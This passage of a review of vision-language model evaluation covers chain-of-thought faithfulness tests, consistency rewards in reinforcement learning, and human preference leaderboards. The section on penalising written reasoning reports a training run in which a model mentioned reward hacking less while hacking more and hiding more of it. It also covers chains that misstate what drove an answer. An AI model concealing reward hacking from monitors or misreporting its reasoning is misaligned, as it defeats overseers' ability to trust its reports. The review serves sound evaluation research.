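| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V\*Bench | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | −4.51 |

Replacing the original crops with wrong ones produced no statistically significant changes. Many of the original crops were also poor evidence. GPT-4o answered 59% of the V\*Bench questions correctly when given only DeepEyes' crops, and 41% when given only Pixel-Reasoner's.

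Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the crops, but call their test a diagnostic probe, not strict proof of cause. The written steps stayed the same when the crops changed, so if the model had already described the correct crop in words, the answer could still depend on that crop through the text. The model also still had the full image.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues changed the original image instead. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), they used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and asked eight open models the same question about both pictures. They measured how far the answer probabilities moved by

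shift = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *p*′ₖ|,

where *p*ₖ and *p*′ₖ are the probabilities of option *k* before and after the removal. If three options go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the shift is 0.3. A faithful explanation should mention the object more often when removing it causes a large shift, so the score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object.

The correlations were weak. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlations averaged 0.200 on questions that need general knowledge and 0.129 on judging whether a picture supports a statement. When the models answered first and explained afterwards, the averages were 0.303 and 0.264. The test measures whether explanations mention the evidence that matters. It doesn't show whether the written steps caused the answer, since an explanation written after the answer can't have caused it.

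Random variation may account for part of the difference. In a check on one model, the editor redrew 500 pictures without removing anything. When the model reasoned first, redrawing alone caused an average shift of 0.079, more than half of the 0.138 caused by removing an object. When it answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096, respectively. The extra noise would tend to lower the correlation for reasoning written before the answer.

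A simpler score in the same study shows how a faithfulness test can be too easy. It counts a failure only if the model's top answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object. Average scores were between 0.90 and 0.95, but a model that never mentions the object would still score 0.95 if its top answer changed in only 5% of cases.

### Useful evidence or false assurance?

Barez and colleagues worry that people treat chains of thought as explanations without testing them. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did so (40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 56%). If a diagnostic system relies on an irrelevant feature of a scan but writes a textbook justification, the justification can make a physician more confident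 in an unreliable diagnosis.

Zaman and Srivastava's results are a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether. Barez and colleagues also support using it for communication and for monitoring models. They expect chains of thought to be more faithful on hard tasks, where the model needs the written steps, than on easy ones it can solve without them. A long calculation from a chart would then be more informative than a one-line account of an object's colour. Faithfulness also depends on training, because pressure on what a model writes can change what it discloses.

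The evidence supports using chains to find problems but not to rule them out. A false claim about the image, a sudden change of answer or a stated reliance on a hint gives a reader a specific reason to doubt a response. Their absence means little unless someone has tested the model. When the image cue was the only cue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it in 40 of the 43 polygon responses that didn't mention it. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did so in 2 of 16. A physician can check a chain's description of a lesion against the scan, but can't tell from the chain whether a label in the corner of the image also influenced the diagnosis. Finding that out requires running the model again with the label removed or changed.

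## What happens to reasoning when models are trained on the score?

The reasoning a model writes before its answer depends partly on what its training rewarded. Many developers now train VLMs by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, scoring the responses much as a benchmark does. If the scoring ignores the reasoning, training can reward a correct answer even when the reasoning contradicts it.

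### How an answer-only reward works

The training program gives the model an image and a question, samples several responses and compares each final answer with the reference. With an answer-only reward, a matching answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, then compares the responses to the same question with each other:

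advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes every token in a response, including those in the reasoning chain, more likely if the response has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose a model writes four responses to the growth-chart question.

| Conclusion of the chain | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.5 cm | 100.5 cm | 1 | +1 |
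| 104 cm | 100.5 cm | 1 | +1 |
| 100.5 cm | 110.5 cm | 0 | −1 |
| 110.5 cm | 110.5 cm | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the response that contradicts itself as much as the sound one. It also discourages the correct reasoning in the third row because the model gave the wrong final number.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined Video-R1-7B, an open model trained with GRPO. On the video benchmark MMVU, 18.4% of the model's responses had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had faulty reasoning but a correct answer.

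Equal rewards explain why training doesn't remove contradictions, but not why it would make them more common. The model may learn shortcuts to the answer that bypass its written reasoning. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in four open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. When the chain and the final answer disagreed, the final answer was more often correct. But in Video-R1-7B the reasoning was usually better than the answer, so shortcuts are probably not the only cause. A model can also reason to one option and then write the letter of another.

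### Higher accuracy without more reliable answers

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured how a model's reasoning changed when it was rewarded only for its final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL, a collection of questions about images, with eight responses per question. They then tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. A judge model extracted the conclusion of each reasoning chain and compared it with the final answer, ignoring differences such as a missing unit.

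Their main measure is reliability-conditioned accuracy (RC-Acc):

RC-Acc = accuracy − share of all responses that are correct but inconsistent.

Training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but RC-Acc only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of responses that were correct but inconsistent with their own reasoning grew from 1.7% to 6.2%. Before training, about one correct answer in 29 lacked support from its own chain of reasoning, and afterwards about one in nine did.

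The average was flat, but results differed between benchmarks. RC-Acc rose on three of them, by up to 3.6 points. On MMMU, the benchmark of college-level questions, RC-Acc fell from 52.6% to 48.2% even though accuracy rose from 55.0% to 55.8%.

RC-Acc peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps and then declined until training ended at step 140. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of all responses that were inconsistent, whether right or wrong, rose from 6% to 19%. Inconsistency was still a good reason to doubt an answer at the end of training, when only about a third of inconsistent responses had a correct answer, compared with 54% of all responses.

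The training questions also affect the outcome. When Jia and colleagues used the same method to train the model on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems without images, its accuracy on the five image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0% and its RC-Acc from 47.2% to 50.7%. Inconsistency fell, so an answer-only reward doesn't always damage the link between reasoning and answer. GSM8K answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so faulty reasoning probably seldom earns a reward. RC-Acc ended at 49.9% in the ViRL comparison run, so the size of the damage also varies between runs on the same data.

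RC-Acc has limits as a measure of reasoning. The judge reads only text, so a chain that misreads the growth chart twice and reaches 100.5 cm because the errors cancel gets full credit. When the options appear only in the picture, the judge can't match letters to options and may flag a sound response. It can also treat an early guess as the chain's conclusion even though the model later corrected it. Jia and colleagues found these problems by reading examples but did not estimate how common they are.

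Judge models can develop the same fault. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a VLM to choose the better of two answers and at first rewarded it only for its choice. The model often argued for one answer and then chose the other. They then used a second VLM to check whether the argument matched the choice, and rewarded the model when it did.

### Ranking the correct responses

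To make training distinguish between good and bad chains, Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the correct responses to each question, with ties allowed. If *K* responses are correct, a response that ranks above *b* others and ties with *c* gets the score

*s* = (*b* + *c*/2) / (*K* − 1).

The program subtracts the average score, which is always 0.5, from each response's score and adds the result to that response's reward. Suppose four responses are correct, and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their total rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers still earn 0, so a well-argued wrong answer never earns more than a poorly argued correct one.

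Ranking also lets the model learn from easy questions. If all eight answers are correct, an answer-only reward gives every response an advantage of zero, but ranking still gives the better chains a positive advantage.

The table compares this reward with two alternatives. One adds a trained scorer's average step-level score, and the other has the judge score each response separately.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | RC-Acc |
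|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer-only reward | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| With separate judge scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

With 2,500 test questions, each accuracy figure has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, so the 2.3-point gain in accuracy from ranking is uncertain. The 7.3-point gain in RC-Acc is much too large to come from the choice of questions. Step scores kept inconsistency low but eliminated nearly all of the accuracy gain. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning chains drifted away from the kind the step scorer had learned to assess.

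Ranking was also more repeatable than separate scoring. When the researchers repeated the scoring four times on the same responses, the average variance of the reward was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scoring. Part of this difference may come from questions with a single correct response, where the ranking reward is always zero.

The judge that ranked the responses had no access to the images either. Its ranking therefore favors clear, logical reasoning chains, and a well-written chain that misdescribes the image can rank above a clumsy but accurate one.

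### Reshuffled options

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, tests a model's reasoning chain by reusing it. After the model answers a multiple-choice question, the program shuffles the options and prompts the model for a new answer, supplying the same image or video and the same chain. The model receives a bonus of 1 if both answers are correct, 0.9 if only one is, 0.3 if it gives the same wrong answer twice, and 0 otherwise.

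The researchers took a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had already been trained on written examples of reasoning and trained it further on 9,200 questions, half about images and half about videos. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's reasoning supported each final answer.

| Training | Consistent, MathVista | Consistent, MMVU | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 85.2% | 82.3% | 56.8% | 61.1% |
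| Answer-only reward | 81.3% | 79.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| ACRE | 87.5% | 82.8% | 59.8% | 63.7% |

The answer-only reward again raised accuracy and lowered consistency. People who checked 50 responses per benchmark found the same order as the judge on MathVista, with 44, 41 and 45 consistent responses. These counts differ by only a few responses, so the check supports the judge only weakly.

In the shuffling test, by contrast, the answer-only reward made the model more consistent. On MMVU, the model kept its answer after shuffling in 31.4% of cases before reinforcement learning, 49.8% with the answer-only reward and 74.6% with ACRE. Huang and colleagues attribute the low starting figure to reasoning chains that end with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C is a different option, so a model that follows its own chain picks the wrong one. The test therefore penalises chains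 that name a letter, even when their reasoning is sound.

ACRE added 24% to training time and works only with multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose the size of the bonuses by comparing scores on MMVU, where accuracy rose most, from 60.8% to 65.6%. That gain is therefore probably somewhat too high, although every setting they tried beat the answer-only reward on MMVU.

### A trained consistency scorer

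CORA also works with open questions. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 label about 90,000 responses as consistent or inconsistent and used most of them to train a small language model as a scorer. During reinforcement learning, the scorer uses the question, reasoning chain and answer to estimate the probability that the chain supports the answer. The higher this probability, the higher the reward for the model being trained.

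For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose and inconsistency fell on all five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, answer reward → CORA | Inconsistent, answer reward → CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial perception) | 77.8% → 78.2% | 8.1% → 7.4% |
| MathVision | 13.0% → 17.0% | 15.8% → 8.3% |
| MathVista | 67.9% → 69.3% | 9.9% → 6.5% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% → 76.6% | 16.3% → 3.4% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% → 31.8% | 12.5% → 2.5% |

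Most of the accuracy gains are small. The largest is on MathVision, where the baseline was weak, with the 3-billion-parameter model scoring 19.0% under the ordinary reward. The inconsistency rates can't be compared with those of Jia and colleagues, because Cao and colleagues count a reasoning chain that reaches no conclusion as inconsistent.

CORA failed to make the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, consistent. On MathVision, it lowered the model's accuracy from 15.4% to 11.7% and raised its inconsistency from 47.0% to 54.8%. On PuzzleVQA, the model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 63.4%, but 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little for a consistency reward to improve.

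Rewarding consistency can also reduce accuracy. CORA computes separate advantages for correctness and consistency and gives consistency less weight. When the researchers simply added the two rewards instead, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell to 0.55%, but accuracy fell to 75.3%, lower than with no consistency reward. Late in training, the responses to a question tend to be all correct or all incorrect, so differences in their combined reward can come mainly from consistency.

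Using GPT-4o-mini as the scorer had a similar effect on CVBench. Inconsistency (5.95% against 7.36%) and accuracy (75.3% against 78.2%) were both lower than with CORA's own scorer, and more responses were consistent but wrong. A model can earn a consistency reward by changing either its reasoning or its answer to remove a contradiction.

Two published examples show the difference between better reasoning and better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. In one, the model had to say which shapes in a drawing contained a kangaroo. Before CORA, it chose the right option even though its reasoning chain placed the kangaroo in the wrong shapes. Afterwards, the chain described the drawing correctly. In the other, the model had to say whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It originally reasoned that the trailer was closer, but correctly answered "traffic cone". After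 CORA, it still noted that the cone looked smaller, then gave the cone's size and position as signs that it was closer. The chain now agrees with the answer, but part of the argument is wrong, because the cone's position near the bottom of the picture is a fair clue that it is closer, while its smaller size is not.

### Penalising what the model writes

Training on the reasoning text can also make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less but did not take fewer of them.

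*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Terms related to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

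If the last two figures describe the same hacks, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1), while the number the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. A reader who inferred the change in behaviour from the 61% fall in related terms would therefore greatly overestimate it. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

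This was not a test of reasoning about images, so the effect may differ in size for VQA, but the same incentive could arise there. A model that loses reward for writing "I remember this value from a growth table" could stop using the table, or it could keep using it and write that it traced the curve instead.

### Should developers train on a measure of reasoning?

One argument for using a measure of reasoning in training is that rewarding only the answer can make a model's explanations worse. On ViRL, an answer-only reward tripled the rate of inconsistent responses. Adding a measure of reasoning repaired much of this damage in all three studies, usually without lowering accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter models. A chain of reasoning that leads to the answer also helps people who have to check the model's work.

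The opposing view is that readable reasoning is valuable as evidence, and that training on it can make that evidence less reliable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour is useful but may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Leaving the reasoning text out of the reward may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in general can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI treats this as an imperfect sign that monitoring will become harder.

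Scorer errors add to the risk, because training favours whatever scores well. CORA's scorer was right on 87% of test examples overall, but it missed 24% of the inconsistent solutions in mathematics. Training on the score may also discourage models from admitting that they are guessing. A model that writes "I can't make out the curve, so I'll guess 100.5 cm" would probably score poorly, because its chain gives no real evidence for the answer, while an invented account of reading the curve would score well. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the instructions for separate judge scores partly address this by telling the judge to consider whether the response handles uncertainty honestly.

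The remedies carry this risk to different degrees. ACRE rewards a chain that leads the model back to the correct answer when the answer options are reordered, rather than one that a judge finds convincing. This comes closer to testing whether the chain affects the answer. An invented account could still pass if it names the correct option in words.

Developers can also use a measure of reasoning to decide when to stop training, without putting it in the reward. In Jia and colleagues' answer-only run, stopping when RC-Acc peaked would have given a score of about 51.2% instead of 47.4%. That improvement is roughly half of what the ranking reward gained. The estimate is somewhat optimistic because the peak was chosen from a fluctuating curve using the test questions themselves.

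A developer who trains a model on one measure of reasoning needs a different measure to check the result. The CORA study comes close to using the same measure twice, since GPT-5 both labelled the scorer's training examples and judged the final responses. None of the three studies measured whether training made the models describe images more accurately or more often mention the cues they followed. Planting the same cues before and after training would show any change in how often the models mention them.

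## What do people's preferences show that accuracy does not?

People may find one response more useful than another even when both are correct and well reasoned. A reference answer doesn't record such preferences, so researchers measure them by showing people two responses to the same question and asking which is better.

### From votes to ratings

On a public voting site, a user uploads an image and asks a question, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The user votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad", and only then learns which models they were. People find comparing two responses easier than giving marks. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first had annotators score image captions from 1 to 5, but they often disagreed because most captions covered the image's main content. Comparing captions in pairs worked better.

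A program then turns the votes into ratings. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, use the Elo system from chess, in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* depends on their ratings *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

If model *i* is rated 100 points higher, *P* is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.562, or 64%, so it still loses about one vote in three.

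In its original form, the system updates both ratings after every vote by *K* × (result − expected result), where *K* is a fixed step size. The rating of a model with a 64% chance of winning rises by 0.36*K* after a win and falls by 0.64*K* after a loss. The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. To avoid this, leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. Bradley–Terry does not allow for ties, so Lu and colleagues count half of them as wins for the left model and half as wins for the right.

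Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1100 on one site can't be compared with 1100 on another. A high rating shows that people prefer a model's responses to the alternatives, not that the responses are good. In WildVision, 16% of votes were "both bad".

### The CHIRP experiment

Roger and colleagues asked people to compare the VLMs whose similar benchmark scores had prompted the audit of GQA. They had paired each of five language models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) with each of four vision encoders (86 million to 1 billion) and trained all 20 combinations on the same data. VLMs with larger language models averaged slightly higher scores across six standard benchmarks, but the size of the vision encoder had no clear effect.

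The researchers first checked whether poor scoring was hiding the expected improvement with size. They let the models write longer answers, then graded a sample by hand and with GPT-4 and two VLMs. Long and short answers were right about equally often, though on different questions. Some of the new grading methods were more accurate than string matching, but none showed the improvement. This suggests that the cause lies in the questions, which asked for short facts.

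Their new benchmark, CHIRP, has 104 open questions without reference answers. Each comes with a picture made by an image generator, so the models can't have seen it in training. The questions ask for descriptions, predictions, ethical judgments and stories, among other things. Participants recruited online compared two responses on five criteria:

- overall preference
- relevance and completeness
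- understanding and reasoning
- describing the image without inventing anything
- the amount and quality of detail

To compare vision encoders, 312 people each judged one pair of responses. Another 520 compared language models of different sizes, and 2,600 judged pairs from all 20 models on overall preference alone.

Human ratings rose with each step in vision-encoder size. They also rose with language-model size, most of all between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the comparison of all 20 models, the two parts also had to be matched in size, since large encoders did badly with the smallest language model and large language models did badly with the smallest encoder.

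People chose the response from the model with the larger encoder in 61.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Each of the six pairs of encoders received only about 52 votes, too few to be sure that preference rises with each step up in encoder size.

The contrast with standard benchmarks is also weaker than it appears. The 312 people compared only the four models that use the largest language model, while the lack of a trend in benchmark scores was across all 20 models. For those four models, scores on two of the benchmarks rose steadily too.

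| Vision encoder | VQAv2 | GQA | ScienceQA, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | 51.8% | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| 307 million | 57.4% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| 632 million | 59.2% | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 1 billion | 63.0% | 47.7% | 42.1% |

The votes therefore agreed with some accuracy scores and disagreed with others. They did not reveal an improvement that every accuracy score had missed.

All 20 models are also weak by current standards. None reached 20% on MM-Vet, a benchmark that combines several visual skills. People comparing two poor responses may choose the one with fewer blunders, but when both are good, they can consider tone or depth. So CHIRP can't show which qualities would decide a vote between today's leading models.

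### GPT-4V and the voters

Roger and colleagues also had GPT-4V choose between the responses. In the comparison of language-model sizes, it agreed with people 69.3% of the time when it reasoned before choosing, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.114. Solving the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.693 − 0.114) / (1 − 0.114) = 0.65.

Chance agreement is this high because the researchers calculated it separately for each pair of models. Suppose people choose the 12-billion model over the 410-million one 80% of the time, and GPT-4V does so 90% of the time. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the comparisons even if their choices on individual questions were unrelated. The low kappa therefore means that GPT-4V agreed with people mostly because it favored the same models overall. Its choices on particular responses matched people's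 votes only about 4 points more often than those overall preferences alone would produce.

Lu and colleagues got a much higher kappa for GPT-4V, 0.56, with 78% agreement on votes that had a winner. Their chance level works out at 50% because they compared choices of the left or right response, and each side won about equally often. At that chance level, the CHIRP result would have a kappa of 0.39, so most of the gap between the two studies comes from their different chance levels. When Lu and colleagues included ties and "both bad" votes, agreement fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34.

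GPT-4V agreed with people less often on vision encoders (64.5%, kappa 0.216). Its ratings did not rise steadily with encoder size, and it rated the second-smallest encoder surprisingly highly. The open model LLaVA-34B agreed with people 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Researchers relying on either model as a judge would have missed the steady rise with encoder size.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. For some questions the votes were circular: response A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Each person judged only one pair, so three people with different tastes can produce such a circle without anyone being inconsistent. GPT-4V had the fewest circles, but its consistency did not make it a better stand-in for people. It chose the larger language model 79.4% of the time, while people chose it only 68.5% of the time. Roger and colleagues do not report how often two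 people agreed on the same pair, so it is unclear how much higher than 69.3% any judge could have scored.

### Votes on people's own questions

Unlike CHIRP, whose questions came from researchers, voting sites let users ask their own questions. WildVision, one such site, collected 8,076 votes over 102 days. In May 2024 it published ratings for 22 models, along with scores for 19 of them on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions.

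Across those 19 models, the rank correlation between MMMU scores and user ratings is about 0.81. Among the 11 models that scored below 40% on MMMU, it is only about 0.2. Accuracy thus predicted which models people would clearly prefer, but was little help in predicting how they would rank models with similar scores. It also failed to predict some preferences between models with larger score gaps. Claude 3 Haiku scored 50.2% on MMMU and CogVLM 32.1%, yet users rated them almost equally, at 1002 and 1016. Some of these differences are probably noise, since one model was in only 100 comparisons.

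Users' votes are a fairly reliable record of preference. In WildVision, two experts agreed with users on 72.5% of 100 samples. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) published 30,000 comparisons from the voting site Chatbot Arena and made a similar check with doctoral students as experts. On 100 comparisons, excluding ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77%. Including ties, the figures were 56% and 59%. A ranking based only on expert votes had a correlation of 0.87 with one based on user votes.

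A typical user therefore predicts an expert's choice nearly as well as another expert does. But the experts, like the users, voted for the response they preferred. If both groups liked a confident tone, they would agree on a confident answer even when it was wrong.

By 13 March 2026, the vision leaderboard of Arena (2026), as the operator of Chatbot Arena is now called, had grown to 102 models and 694,202 votes. A Google model led with 1288 ± 8 points, followed by another with 1279 ± 10. A lead of 9 points corresponds to a 51% chance of winning a vote, so users hardly preferred one to the other. The first model had a 91% chance of winning a vote against the last, which had 883 points. The margins of error also make many ranks uncertain. For example, the model in tenth place could belong anywhere from 5th to 18th. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site was still adding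 vision models in October.

### Length and formatting

People may vote for a response because it is longer or better laid out. Chou and colleagues estimated this effect by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ · *z*), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here β is a model's strength, *z* contains the normalised differences between the two responses in length, headings, lists and bold text, and γ measures how much each difference affects the vote. The program estimates β and γ together, and ranking the models by β gives a leaderboard adjusted for style.

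Length mattered most, and formatting had much smaller effects. The coefficient for length was 0.27 overall, so if two models are equally strong, one unit of extra length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%. The coefficient was 0.46 for captions, which raises the chance to 61%, and 0.19 for homework questions, which raises it to 55%.

Chou and colleagues suggest that style decides more votes when both responses are acceptable. Users marked both responses as bad in 11% of caption comparisons and 31% of homework comparisons. After the adjustment for style, the open model InternVL2-26B and Reka Flash, which both wrote unusually long responses, fell in most categories, and Claude 3 Haiku rose.

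The adjustment can also discount detail that people have good reason to value. A longer caption may mention more of what is in the picture, and the formula can't separate useful length from padding. Chou and colleagues attribute InternVL2-26B's high rank for captions largely to style. Cheng and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the content, and to mark down the longer of two similar captions if it was noticeably too long. The model still came third among the 14 VLMs they ranked, which they attribute to its large vision encoder. Either its captions really were good, or the annotators could not ignore length even when told to.

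### Preferences for detailed captions

CapArena (Cheng and colleagues) collected 6,522 votes on detailed captions between October 2024 and February 2025. The annotators, mostly graduate students in language processing, compared captions written by 14 VLMs and by people. They judged precision and coverage of the important content, and strictly penalized invented objects.

GPT-4o came first with 1171 points, ahead of the human captions with 1142. Cheng and colleagues describe this as reaching or even surpassing human performance. With a 29-point lead, GPT-4o should win 54% of direct comparisons with the human captions, but it won 49% of 83, so it is safer to describe the two as about equal.

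Standard benchmarks predicted these results poorly. InternVL2-26B did well despite a relatively low MMMU score, and POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, hardly separated good captioners from bad ones.

Cheng and colleagues then checked how well automatic metrics predicted the votes. The first column of numbers shows the share of individual votes that each method matched, counting ties. The second shows the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the models and the ranking based on human votes.

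| Method | Individual votes | Order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| Choosing the longer caption | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| BLEU | 47.4% | 0.424 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |

METEOR compares words with a reference but also accepts synonyms and shared word stems. CLIPScore needs no reference and measures how similar the image and caption embeddings are. Choosing the longer caption predicted individual votes better than any of these four metrics. CIDEr and CLIPScore, which date from a time when captions were about ten words long, tended to rank the models in the reverse of the voters' order.

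METEOR and caption length matched a fair share of individual votes but ranked models less reliably, because each consistently favoured certain models. GPT-4o's errors were spread more evenly across models, so more of them cancelled out over many captions.

### Can a checklist predict preferences?

If people prefer responses that get the important details right, a strict check of those details should rank models much as people's votes do. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,038 crowded or detailed images and 10,718 criteria. Three VLMs drafted and revised a long description of each image, and people verified it. Gemini 3 Pro then used the description to write "must-right" criteria, which cover essential facts, and "easy-wrong" criteria, which cover details that models often miss or invent.

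A judge model checks a caption against each criterion. A caption that fails any must-right criterion scores zero, and any other caption scores the share of easy-wrong criteria it meets. With about four must-right criteria per image, a model that meets each with an independent probability of 90% would meet all of them only about 66% of the time. Wei and colleagues argue that people judge descriptions in a similar way, since one wrong digit in a financial table can make a description useless however good the rest is.

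The checklist scores ranked five models in the same order as Arena's vision ratings, a rank correlation of 1. Two older caption benchmarks agreed less well with the ratings. Random scores would match the order of five models only once in 120 tries on average, so the result is probably not luck. But the five models' scores differ widely, from 12.6% for GPT-4o to 60.8% for GPT-5.4, so even a rough measure might order them correctly. The best four of the 25 models Wei and colleagues tested scored between 68.8% and 70.1%. None of these four was in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether the checklist can predict preferences between leading models.

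The checklist seems less sensitive to length than voters. The correlation between a caption's length and its score was close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. Length is therefore less likely to explain the match with the votes, although two models are a small sample.

### What voters can't check

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Suppose one model reads the growth chart correctly and answers "100.5 cm", and another answers "104 cm" but explains percentiles clearly. A user who doesn't trace the curve has good reason to vote for the second response. Chou and colleagues stress that their leaderboard measures preference and was not designed to test factual accuracy. Checking also takes time. The CapArena annotators spent an average of 142 seconds on each pair, and visitors to a free website have little reason to spend that long.

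Blind people face this problem with nearly every image, because they can't check a description against the image. If a model misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, a sighted voter can notice the error, but a blind user may have to judge the response by its fluency and detail alone. Cheng and colleagues name help for visually impaired people as an important use of captions, but none of their annotators had a visual impairment. Chou and colleagues list visual assistance, along with medicine, among the uses that their data underrepresent. Sighted people's votes also can't show which details a blind user needs first. Measuring both accuracy and usefulness to blind users would take preferences from blind users and a separate check of the facts by someone who can see the image.

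Voters are unrepresentative in other ways too. Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and questions that most of their users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. In WildVision, the most popular images came from entertainment, such as games and films. The same people may also ask different things when they are voting. On Chatbot Arena, users asked for captions, jokes and stories more often in anonymous comparisons. They brought more homework and diagrams to models they had chosen, which Chou and colleagues suspect they use for everyday work.

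The choice of voters can change a ranking considerably. InternVL2-26B was 9th overall, but 4th in Chinese conversations and 14th in Russian ones. A hospital or school can't tell from an overall rating which model its own staff would prefer.

### Choosing which model to submit

Developers can also influence a leaderboard by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some developers test models privately, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the most extreme case it reports, one developer tested 27 private versions. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

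Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread and was unrelated to real votes. Arena estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. It also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

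The two estimates differ mainly in how much the versions vary. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. Random variation in the votes is much smaller. Models with about 3,000 votes on the March 2026 leaderboard have margins of 12 or 13 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 6, and the best of ten identical versions would gain about 10 points. The best of 50 would gain about 14, close to Arena's estimate.

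A gain of 100 points is therefore possible only if users really like some versions much more than others. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But the best version by this standard is the one the site's users prefer, possibly for its length or tone. A developer who submits only one version also cannot choose among several.

Even the smaller estimate matters at the top of the table, where 14 points separated first place from fourth in March 2026. In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until users had cast 2,000 new votes after the release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

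## Can a model judge replace human raters?

Every new model needs new human ratings, so many researchers have a judge model rate the responses instead. Whether this works depends on how they use the ratings. A judge could rank models in the same order as people and still be wrong about many individual responses, because those errors can cancel out in an average.

### Three judging formats

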